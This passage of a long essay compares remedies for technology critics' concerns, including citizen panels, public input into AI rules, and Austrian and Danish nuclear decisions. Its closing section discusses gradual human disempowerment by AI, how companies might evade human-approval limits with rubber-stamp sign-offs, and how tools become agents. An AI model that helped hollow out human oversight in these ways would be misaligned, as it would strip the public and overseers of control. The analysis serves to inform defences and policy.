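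The panel's report had almost no political effect. Fifteen or so citizens had found real weaknesses in a method that the government relied on, but the government went on using it. Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the report, which the coordinator called disappointing and unusual. Blok suggests that the parties had already taken positions and that the government was committed to environmental economics whatever the panel thought. He could not observe the panel's private discussions, so his account of what persuaded its members rests partly on inference from their report, but the evidence of parliament's lack of interest does not.

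### Britain debates genetically modified crops

The same summer, Britain tried to involve far more people in a decision about whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Many voters distrusted both the crops and the companies that sold them. The government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, whose stated aim included informing it about public views "particularly at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). Ministers promised to take lay opinion into account along with expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

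Six regional events led to several hundred local meetings that anyone could attend. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that participants returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also recruited ten small groups of people who had not been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members learned about the subject between meetings.

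Just over half of those who responded to the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The small groups were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. After two weeks of learning about the technology, they were more convinced that it could have medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks.

Independent evaluators who had watched the planning from the inside concluded that the debate had exaggerated public hostility, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). They were probably right, because people with strong opinions are more likely to spend an evening at a public meeting. The bias mattered less for the government's decision on whether to allow commercial planting soon, because both the campaigners in the open meetings and the undecided people in the small groups opposed this.

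In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. It based these decisions mainly on field trials, which had found that the way farmers would manage the beet and rape harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon withdrew it, complaining that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore planted no commercial GM crops, as most participants had wished, but the field trials and Bayer's withdrawal explain this at least as well as the debate does. The public's views may have encouraged ministers to set strict conditions.

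### Advice without power

Some participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds and were using GM Nation? as a smokescreen. Critics argue more generally that a government that consults citizens without giving them any power can ignore their recommendations and still claim to have listened. They say this makes the decision look more democratic than it was and leaves opponents with less to complain about.

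Horst and Irwin show that officials sometimes favour dialogue because they want to avoid trouble. In 2004 two British scientific academies recommended an early public debate on nanotechnology, before "deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". Tony Blair, the prime minister, had wanted Britain to be at ease with radical knowledge. An organiser who wants to avoid trouble can count a debate as a success when people stop objecting, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

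The critics could use some of Sclove's own arguments. He tells policymakers that citizen panels help to avoid costly controversy, and he reports that European companies came to like them as a cheap way to gauge reactions to a product. He also cites a 1991 European Commission study, which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. Sclove thinks people accept decisions that respond to their concerns, but a critic could reply that the conferences had merely soothed them, which would also explain the finding.

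He has stronger arguments. He thinks people have a democratic right to be heard because they pay for technologies through taxes and purchases and live with the results. They also speak more freely about right and wrong than experts, who may fear looking unprofessional, and they often know things that experts do not. In the 1970s a Canadian judge, Thomas Berger, led an inquiry into a gas pipeline through the far north and heard from nearly 1,000 Indigenous people at hearings in 35 remote settlements. Inuit hunters improved the inquiry's understanding even of technical matters, such as how drifting ice gouges the seabed. The government rejected the original route.

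The Berger inquiry probably influenced the government more than most lay panels have, but its witnesses also had more power. They had unresolved claims to land that the pipeline would cross, and a judge with an official commission was taking their evidence. Without these advantages, even good testimony might have had less effect.

Some members of Congress feared that citizen panels would usurp their authority. Sclove finds this hard to take seriously, since the panels only advise and legislators already talk to lobbyists every day. His argument answers that fear well, but it relies on legislators being free to ignore the panels, which is the critics' main point.

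However, the critics' argument does not fit GM Nation?, which drew thousands of hostile responses and so was a poor way to prepare the public to accept GM crops. It fits the Danish economics conference better, because the government had already chosen its policy. A panel seems more likely to matter when the decision is still open and the decision-makers have promised in advance to respond.

Goodin and Dryzek's clearest example of such a promise comes from electoral reform rather than technology. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider its voting system, and promised a referendum on any change they proposed. They proposed one, and nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it the next year, just short of the 60 per cent required. The proposal failed, but the promise of a referendum meant that it could not be ignored.

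Sclove's proposal for the United States included no such promise. After several attempts to revive the old office failed, he suggested a network of universities, science museums and research institutes that would combine expert studies with lay panels. The network would be independent of Congress, so it could choose its own subjects and experiment with methods. It was set up as ECAST and has since run citizen forums for NASA and other agencies. Sclove recognised that a congressional body would have more influence, but thought Congress was unlikely to create one soon.

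### Denmark closes its board

The Danish board had the official status that Sclove's network lacked, but it later lost that status. In his New Year's speech for 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he thought was stifling popular debate. His government then listed committees to abolish, including the Board of Technology, which was known around the world for making experts answer to ordinary people. The board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, the board had held its latest consensus conference in 2005, as part of a European project, and had no plans for another.

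Rasmussen's party lost power in 2011. That autumn the new centre-left government ended the board's public funding, and in 2012 the board became a private non-profit foundation that has to find money for each project. It still organises citizen panels but is no longer parliament's permanent adviser.

This history counts against Sclove's idea that public participation would give an assessment office a constituency. A third of Danes had heard of the conferences, yet governments of both right and left could cut the board without losing much political support. Only about 15 people sat on each panel, and everyone else had at most read about it. Danish wind power was much better protected in the 1990s because so many voters owned shares in turbines.

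Horst and Irwin think the conferences should not be judged only by their effect on policy. In their view the conferences expressed an old Danish ideal, associated with the nineteenth-century priest and poet N. F. S. Grundtvig, that ordinary people understand the common good better than the learned do. This may explain why Danes took to the conferences so readily. But Rasmussen appealed to the same ideal when he attacked the experts, so it did not protect the board either.

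### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Companies that develop AI have tried a newer form of public input. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles. During training, a model compares possible answers with the principles and learns to prefer answers that fit them. Anthropic's staff wrote the original constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write another one.

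The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast about 38,000 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers kept statements that had support in both groups. They dropped one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. Staff then merged similar statements and rewrote them for use in training.

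About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The models scored about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

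The researchers reasonably counted this as a success, since public input had not made the model worse, but the result also means that most users would hardly have noticed the difference. The experiment affected a commercial product in one respect, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 with an added principle on respect for disability rights, taken from the public list. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts and feedback from Claude models, but without a comparable public vote.

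Unlike members of a consensus conference, participants heard no experts and never discussed anything with each other, so the result recorded opinions they already held or formed in a few minutes. But the method included many more people than a Danish panel, and the organisers showed that they could turn a public text directly into training material. A parliament has no equivalent step, because someone always has to draft and pass a law.

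### OpenAI and its Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered ten grants of 100,000 dollars each to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Teams could, for example, ask the public when a chatbot should criticise public figures. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In early 2024 it set up a small team to develop the ideas further.

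OpenAI linked public input to its rules most directly in August 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to questions on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. Researchers compared these preferences with the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, the researchers drafted possible changes, and OpenAI adopted some, largely as clarifications. It held back others, including broader permission for political messages tailored to particular audiences and for erotic content for adults.

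This exercise did more than most consensus conferences because OpenAI published what it had changed and what it had declined to change, so readers can compare its response with what the public wanted. But the company wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which disagreements mattered. It may have been right to refuse mass-produced political persuasion even if many participants would have allowed it, but participants had no way to make the company follow their views.

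### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Public bodies and non-profit organisations have also consulted citizens about AI, usually with more discussion and less direct access to a model.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers asked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot, over three weekends | How the European Union should deal with AI | No law that can be traced to it |
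| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, from 200,000 invited at random by text message | What to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many made with AI | A law on online fraud, passed in July 2024 |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round | What people hope for, fear and expect from AI | Published data for companies and governments, with no duty to respond |

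The Belgian government organised its panel while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, which gave the panel a prominent audience. But negotiators had agreed on the main European law on AI in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. Its members could therefore comment on how governments should apply the law, but not affect its contents.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues, which are closer to a repeated survey than to an assembly. An earlier global exercise shows how hard it is to do more. In September 2009, a project led from Denmark brought together about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries for a day of discussion on climate change, at a cost of 3.5 million dollars. Ambassadors discussed the results in the Danish parliament building, but the United Nations summit in Copenhagen that December ended without a binding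 treaty. A global panel has to persuade many governments at once, whereas a national panel can address a single government that is able to pass a law.

Taiwan had the best result. Scammers were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments, and social media companies were earning money from the advertisements. The participants discussed remedies in small online groups and strongly supported making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement. The ministry for digital affairs used their conclusions in drafting a bill, and within four months parliament had passed a law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements or face fines.

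The ministry already wanted to act, and nearly all voters opposed fraud, so the assembly was probably not the main reason for the law. But it helped answer the objection that checking advertisers would threaten free speech, because a cross-section of the public had considered that risk and still supported the checks. The rule also applies to platforms that most Taiwanese already used every day, whereas the Danish panels had their clearest successes with products few people would miss, such as irradiated food.

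## Why did most of the remedies fail to spread?

Few of the remedies changed a technology in everyday use, though Taiwan's law on advertisements did. The table applies the same four tests to all six remedies. Its entries are rough judgements, and some rows combine very different trials.

| Remedy | Did people try it? | Did it keep its promise? | Did it last? | Did it shift control over a technology people already depended on? |
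|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal refusal | Yes, in small circles and in Amish districts | Largely, since it promised independence rather than victory | A few years at a time in Bordeaux, over a century among the Amish | Hardly; the Amish mostly refused early |
| Democratic technics | Partly, at Lucas and in Scandinavian print shops | It protected some jobs and skills but launched no products at Lucas | Five to ten years | Slightly, when printers influenced new equipment |
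| Convivial tools | Yes, in early personal computing | It gave people access but little control | A few years, though free software continues | No |
| Appropriate technology | Yes, in many countries | Mostly not, apart from the treadle pump and Danish turbines | About ten years in the United States, longer abroad | For a time, in Danish electricity |
| Epistemological Luddism | Rarely under that name, but researchers ran similar trials | Yes, people learned things they had not noticed | Days or weeks | Once, by accident, in San Francisco |
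| Participatory technology assessment | Yes, in Denmark and elsewhere | Panels gave informed advice, which governments sometimes used | About 25 years as an official body in Denmark | Rarely; Taiwan is the best case |

Every remedy found people willing to try it, and most did part of what their advocates had promised. They fell short mainly because most did not spread or last. A good explanation also has to account for the treadle pump, the Danish turbines and the Amish rules, which did spread or last.

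### The advantage of being there first

Winner objected that rules for new designs leave the old systems in place. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an old system can keep out a better one even when everybody chooses sensibly. He modelled technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Each person chooses once, and keeps whichever option was worth more at that moment.

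Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss one of his examples. The first adopter gets 10 from the old technology and only 4 from the new one, but the new one is better once more than thirty people use it. Simple formulas fit this description. If *n* people have already chosen a technology, it is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to the next person if it is the old one and 4 + 0.3*n* if it is the new one.

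| People who have already chosen it | Value of the old technology to the next person | Value of the new technology to the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |
| 200 | 30 | 64 |

Suppose 100 people have chosen the old technology before anyone offers the new one. To the next person, the old technology is worth 20 and the new one is worth 4, so that person chooses the old one, which makes it worth 20.1 to the person after that. The new technology never gets a user, although it would have been worth far more with 100 users.

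A subsidy of 10 changes nothing, because 14 is still less than 20. A subsidy of slightly more than 16 is enough to win the first user, and each new user reduces the subsidy needed to win the next. After 54 subsidised users, at a total cost of about 435, everyone chooses the new technology without a subsidy. Arthur likewise concluded that a small subsidy will not revive an excluded technology, but a large one can drive out its rival.

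In his fuller model, people also have different tastes. Suppose a traveller would value the train 3 units more than the car if both were equally popular, and each user of either one adds 0.1 to its value. Once the car has over 30 more users than the train, she drives, even though she still likes trains better. A city can therefore fill up with drivers before any of them has undergone what Winner called reverse adaptation.

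Lock-in of this kind does happen. The article *Path Dependence* gives railway gauge as an example. Most engineers have favoured tracks wider than the standard, but railways kept building to the width that the earliest modern lines had adopted for historical reasons.

Keeping an inferior technology is not always a mistake, though. People may have judged that they would lose more than they gained by replacing it. If only 100 more people will ever choose, they get 2,495 in total by staying with the old technology and 1,885 by switching. If 200 more will choose, switching gives them 6,770 instead of 5,990.

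Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often shape later ones, but call this a market failure only if people could have known at the time that another choice was better and had a practical way to make it. They think such cases are rare, because somebody who sees that a new technology is superior can buy the rights to it, subsidise the first users and profit from the later ones. Video recorders are their main case. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours instead of two, and within months VHS was ahead.

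Their argument is a good reply to the claim that an early lead always wins, but it gives the critics of technology little hope. Nobody owns walking or citizens' panels, so no investor can lose money on their first users and recover it later. Illich meant convivial tools to leave their users independent of any manager, which also makes the tools hard to profit from. A government can pay instead, as Denmark's did for its early turbines.

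Lock-in explains much of the trouble with cars and telephones, but it has little to do with why the Lucas heat pump and the African tool carriers failed to spread. Managers stopped the heat pump before any customer could choose it, and farmers rejected the tool carriers because separate ploughs and carts worked better.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee why they should. Once they can see the harm, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming," as he put it in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that change is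 politically difficult because, by the time the risks are clear, the technology has supporters who benefit from its survival.

Two of the remedies face opposite sides of this dilemma. A citizens' panel usually meets early, when a parliament can still act but the experts are guessing. Winner's disconnections come late, when people can learn a lot about their dependence but have already built their lives around the technology.

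Planners can make the problem worse without meaning to. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build plenty of power stations. Consumers use more power because of the extra supply, which makes the forecast look correct. Similarly, widening a congested freeway can attract more traffic, which then seems to justify the widening.

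Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised people to choose technologies that they can correct cheaply if they choose wrongly, and to keep several options open. He gave four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital, and depends on specialised infrastructure. Large units may produce more cheaply, but they make it more expensive for a society to change course later.

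Small technology is usually easier to abandon, which is a better argument for it than the lists of virtues that some enthusiasts compiled. A village can sell a 22-kilowatt turbine it regrets buying, while a country that abandons a nuclear programme has to write off billions. But size and capital do not fully determine how hard a technology is to give up. Smartphones are small, and their owners replace them every few years, yet few people could easily do without them.

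Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them influence. The workers at Lucas who unknowingly made missile parts would have needed to be identified as affected and given a say.

### Who pays for going without?

Refusing a technology is hardest for whoever goes first. Suppose a household loses 1,000 dollars' worth of convenience a year by giving up its car, which makes the street quieter and safer, a benefit worth 1.50 dollars a year to each of 1,000 neighbouring households. The neighbours gain 1,500 dollars between them, but the household is 1,000 dollars worse off. If all 1,001 households gave up their cars, each would lose 1,000 dollars and gain 1,500. The students who wanted money to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid for everyone to quit, faced a similar problem.

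Whether a remedy benefited people who adopted it before others did helps to explain which remedies spread. A farmer who bought a treadle pump could earn more in the next dry season, whatever the neighbours did, and a Danish turbine brought its owners an income from the start. People who gave up a car or a telephone had to wait for others to do the same before they saw the benefit. Amish districts avoid this wait by making a rule that applies to everyone at once.

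Competition can make it harder to go without a technology. Skolt families who could not afford snowmobiles had to leave herding. Collingridge thought that competition between firms or countries also narrows people's imagination. According to Genus and Stirling, he believed that rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for a different one.

Competition seems decisive when people who forgo a technology must sell the same product at a higher cost, or could lose a war, but many technologies put people in neither position. Amish furniture makers, for example, limit their use of technology and have plenty of customers. People often say that a rival will overtake anyone who holds back, without checking what happened to those who did.

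### Sponsors and imitators

London's workshops, California's Office of Appropriate Technology and Congress's assessment office all closed because a government turned against them or no longer wanted to pay. The Danish Board of Technology lost its official role in the same way. Losing a sponsor explains when these bodies closed, but few people had taken up their ideas even while the money lasted. The deeper weakness was probably that they had no base of supporters like the Danish turbine owners.

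Some remedies spread only in part, without what their inventors cared about most. Managers adopted participatory design without giving employees a veto, and energy companies adopted wind power without the local co-operatives. Many of Britain's early organic growers wanted small mixed farms that sold to people nearby. When supermarkets began selling organic food, they wanted large, uniform supplies all year round, so they imported most of it and favoured big specialist growers.

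Some of these remedies still brought benefits, since shoppers got food grown without most synthetic pesticides and Denmark got clean electricity. Absorption is also too easy to apply as an explanation, because a critic can describe any partial success that way. It is most convincing where the people with money had a clear reason to keep one part of a remedy and drop the other. In participatory design, employers had reason to keep users' advice, which improves a product, and to drop users' veto, which limits the employer's authority.

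### Were the critics simply wrong?

The simplest explanation is that the remedies offered people less of what they wanted, so people rejected them. The critics wrote during the greatest improvement in living standards in history. Since 1950, world life expectancy has risen from about 46 years to about 73, and the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from more than one in five to fewer than one in 25. Average income per person, after inflation, has more than quadrupled. Large factories, power grids, fertiliser plants and hospitals contributed a great deal to this, and no network of craft workshops has made a comparable contribution.

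Winner would answer such figures by arguing that technical systems shape what people want, but many of the people who chose modern goods had grown up without them and knew what they were leaving. The Skolts had herded on skis before they bought snowmobiles. Bangladeshi farmers who had worked treadle pumps for years replaced them with diesel engines when they could afford to. Outsiders can see that an Amish life is possible, but hardly any choose it. Most of the critics were professors and writers whose own basic needs were already met.

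The critics have a fair reply to part of this. Mumford objected to the terms on which people received the goods, but never denied that the goods were real. A country also doesn't have to accept every technology to get the gains. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics saved many of those children, and none of the three requires a 23-lane freeway.

The critics can also say that people may use a technology without being glad it exists, as in the TikTok experiment. But that result did not hold for digital maps, and the critics usually wrote about technology as a whole.

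The critics were probably wrong about the overall balance, and Illich was clearly wrong about medicine. This largely explains why so few people adopted remedies that meant accepting less. Mumford and Illich openly asked people to do that, whereas the treadle pump and the Danish turbines gave their owners more. But popular taste cannot explain the outcome at Lucas, where the workforce wanted to make heat pumps and the directors refused, or why voters have occasionally rejected a technology that their government had already paid for.

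### A power station that never opened

The nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was completed but has never run. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* records that construction began in 1971 and cost several billion schillings. According to the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the plant was finished and had all its permits by June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided to hold a referendum on it. The group recalls that the strongest argument for opening the plant was the money already spent.

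On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Austria might have had nuclear power if the campaign had gone slightly differently.

Parliament banned it that December. The owners kept the plant in working order for several years in case politicians changed their minds, then agreed in March 1985 to wind up the company. *After the Referendum*, the Zwentendorf plant's own history, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros. The plant's trained staff found work elsewhere in the energy industry, some in German nuclear plants.

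An almost even split over nuclear power then turned into a consensus against it. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* describes this opposition as part of how Austrians now see their country, largely because of the fight over Zwentendorf. In Arthur's model, small early events can commit a society to a technology for a long time, and Austria's experience suggests that they can also commit a society to doing without one.

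The vote came late, after the money had been spent, but before any household had used the plant's electricity. Austria already got most of its power from rivers, and its utilities later built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away. Voters could also avoid Collingridge's dilemma, because other countries had run reactors for more than twenty years and Austrians could learn about the risks before they depended on the technology themselves.

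### Denmark decides before it builds

Denmark stopped earlier. It had a strong tradition of nuclear research, led by the physicist Niels Bohr, but its utilities pressed ahead with plans for power stations only in early 1974, after the oil crisis. They had good reason to, since imported oil had met about 88 per cent of the country's energy needs in 1970. Meyer (2019), in *Denmark Short Country Report*, divides the decision that followed into three steps.

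In 1974 a new campaign group, the OOA, demanded that the Danish parliament, not a minister, decide on nuclear power, and only after a national debate on energy. The government agreed and paid for the debate. In 1976 it postponed licensing any plant because the governing Social Democrats were divided, the public was hostile and nobody had settled where to store the waste. On 29 March 1985 parliament voted to remove nuclear power from future energy plans. A month later it cancelled the claims to the sites set aside for reactors, so that a later government could not quietly revive them.

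Meyer stresses that the OOA's campaign was well organised and avoided confrontation. The OOA also faced a weaker industry than campaigners elsewhere did. Danish manufacturing consisted mostly of small firms, few of which expected to gain much from reactors. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, nuclear power did not yet have many supporters who depended on it.

Eleven years of delay also gave Denmark time to find other energy sources. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean air* describes a 1981 plan that relied on Danish oil and gas, energy saving, and district heating from power stations. Coal filled much of the gap in electricity long before wind could. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have, and burning coal has done much more than nuclear power to warm the climate. Denmark and Austria effectively restrained nuclear power, but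 that does not prove they were wise to do so.

Neither country fell behind its rivals, and both are among the richest in Europe, which counts against the idea that those who abstain from a technology always lose out to competitors. But both are connected to the grids of neighbours that have run reactors, so, like the Amish carpenter who hires a van, they could rely on others who used the technology they had rejected.

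The Danish decision is not permanent either. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy in Denmark* reports that in May 2025 the country began a formal review of whether to lift the ban.

### What the failures lacked

Most of the remedies that failed had no binding force. The Lucas stewards could publish a plan but not make the company follow it, and Danish lay panels could only advise. The successful remedies led to binding decisions. The Austrian referendum led to a law within two months, the Danish parliament gave up the reactor sites, and the Amish council meeting binds its members.

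A remedy was also less likely to spread if it offered no working substitute, because people rarely vote to go without something they need. Austrians and Danes could get enough electricity without nuclear reactors. But the American movement's solar collectors often did not work, and a Houston commuter who gives up driving has no good way to get to work.

Acting early matters too, but it seems less essential. Late restraint is evidently possible, though it is slower and easier to undo. San Francisco demolished a freeway that drivers had used for thirty years, because they had already managed without it after an earthquake. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although nuclear power had supplied almost a third of its electricity around 2000, but it needed more than twenty years and reversed course once. Sweden already had reactors in operation when it held a referendum in 1980.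 Voters chose to phase them out much later, and some are still running.

These comparisons cannot prove that a binding decision, a substitute and early timing are enough to hold back a technology. Austria and Denmark are small, rich democracies that rejected the same technology within a few years of each other, and they attract attention because they succeeded. A proper test would also include any places that had all three advantages and still failed, and nobody seems to have listed them.

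Nuclear power is also unusually easy to forbid. A reactor takes years to build, needs a licence and stands in one known place, so a government can stop it with a single decision. The features that Collingridge saw as signs that a technology would be hard to correct later also make it easier to refuse at the start. A government that banned smartphones would have to enforce the ban on millions of owners, most of whom would have voted against it.

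## Which remedies could preserve human influence over AI-run systems?

Austrians could stop their nuclear power station with a single vote, but the use of AI seldom depends on one decision. Companies and public offices adopt it task by task, and each step usually looks sensible on its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such steps could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

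### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also just by being needed. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a company has to make things that wage earners want to buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

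Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, which would leave people little other work to move to. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers and taxpayers. They also lose some of the influence they exert deliberately, since a strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers. Employers who keep people on face higher costs than rivals who replace them with AI. The loss of influence can also spread to politics, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

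People might not notice this for a long time. In one version Kulveit and colleagues describe, most people get richer through shares or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. This resembles Mumford's magnificent bribe, but it is more worrying because a system that does not need people's cooperation has less reason to keep paying them than the one Mumford described, which depended on it.

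Mumford thought in 1964 that automation had already ended this need, but he was at least premature, since the Lucas workers could still disrupt production in the 1970s. Institutions also sometimes serve people they don't need. Rich democracies pay pensions to retired people whose labour nobody needs, largely because those people vote. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Being needed probably helps people keep their influence, but good institutions can preserve much of it for some time after the need has gone.

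### A benefits office with four caseworkers

An invented example makes the remedies easier to compare. A public office decides 2,000 claims for disability and housing support each week. Each claim takes about an hour, so the office employs 50 caseworkers for 40 hours a week. It then buys an AI system that reads the forms, medical letters and bank records and issues a decision within minutes. The office keeps four caseworkers to supervise it.

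Most claimants gain at first, because they get an answer in a day instead of six weeks. Some of the old caseworkers were slow or prejudiced, and two caseworkers could reach different decisions on the same facts. But they also told managers when a form confused people and gave extra time to claimants in hospital. A minister who wanted to cut payments unlawfully needed 50 people to go along with it, and any of them could object, resign or call a journalist. Now the minister only needs a technician to change the system's instructions.

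The office would become more important as AI spread, with more people applying to it and fewer working in it. If people lose their wages to AI and the state supports them from taxes on AI companies, they depend on a government that has less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it restores people's incomes by making them rely more on the state's goodwill.

### Four responses and a warning

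Kulveit and colleagues group the possible responses under four headings. The last column applies them to the benefits office.

| Response | Some of their proposals | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss of influence | Track AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws | Publish how many claims no person looked at, and how many appeals succeed |
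| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue, restrict AI ownership of assets | Let only a person refuse a claim |
| Strengthen people's influence | Build faster democratic procedures, require understandable AI, develop AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | Give claimants help with appeals and a say in the rules |
| Align whole systems | Study how institutions made up of people and AI could go on serving people | Nobody knows yet |

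"Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence, and predicts that limits on AI will serve mostly as stopgaps. A limit usually means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable that thing is, the harder people will try to evade the limit. For example, a company might meet a requirement for human approval by paying someone to sign every decision without giving them time to think. Limits also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because a country that forgoes AI may fall behind the others.

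This warning applies less to the benefits office than to a bank or an army. The benefits office has no rival that can take its claimants, so the pressure to automate comes from its budget and waiting list, and a parliament can change both. A stopgap can also be useful for a long time, as in Denmark, which kept much of its wind power in local hands for about 25 years. Kulveit and colleagues hope limits could be steps towards something more robust, but they have no clear picture of what that would be.

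### Tool AI as a convivial tool

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, apply Illich's idea of conviviality to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They think AI can be convivial as "tool AI", a specialised system that a person uses to solve a particular problem, but not when it is "agentic", meaning that it makes decisions and acts on people's behalf. One example they give of a useful tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also favour a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

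A tool of this kind could help the benefits office by finding missing documents, translating letters and listing the rules that apply to a claim. A caseworker would still decide each claim. If the tool halved the time per claim, 25 caseworkers could handle all 2,000 claims. The office would save half its caseworkers' wages, and a minister with an unlawful plan would still need the cooperation of 25 people.

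A tool can become a decision-maker without any change in the software. If the system also recommends whether to pay, and managers expect each caseworker to close 200 claims a week instead of 80, caseworkers will soon accept nearly every recommendation. Programmers can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by writing a short program that carries out its answers. A law that distinguished tools from agents would therefore have to consider how an office used the system as well as how its makers designed it.

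Illich's own test was also stricter, because it required people to be free not to use a tool and to be independent of its managers. A caseworker whose employer requires a particular company's model meets neither condition, even if the model never acts by itself. O'Neill and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that co-operatives, non-profit bodies or an international laboratory should own advanced AI. But they say little about who would take it from its present owners, and a reviewer found the same gap in Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power*.

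Some services have too few staff to easily refuse AI agents. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) discusses care for people with dementia, of whom Britain has nearly a million. One well-regarded form of support needs a case officer for every 40 patients, or about 25,000 nationwide, and Calvo and Peters doubt that Britain could find or pay for that many. A conversational system could check on patients and respond to urgent needs at any hour.

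Calvo and Peters want designers to judge an AI system by how it affects relationships between people. Health services often count contacts with patients, and a chatbot could raise that number enormously while relatives and nurses visited less. In one project they cite, experts, carers and patients helped to design voice exercises that people with early dementia and their carers did together. Judging systems by their effect on relationships is closer to Illich's purpose than a rule against agents, since a system can act on its own and still bring people together. It is also harder to enforce, because Calvo and Peters know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense, and the psychological questionnaires they recommend record how individuals feel, not how a family is getting on.

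### Can people oversee what they do not understand?

One of Winner's design rules was that non-experts should be able to understand a technology. Winter (2026) argues similarly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI's capabilities cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The European Union's AI Act already contains a version of this idea. It treats systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override a decision and stop the system. An office that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and someone who receives an adverse decision can ask what part the AI played.

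These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a fair reason for delay, but the delay also gives offices another 16 months to dismiss the staff who could have overseen the AI.

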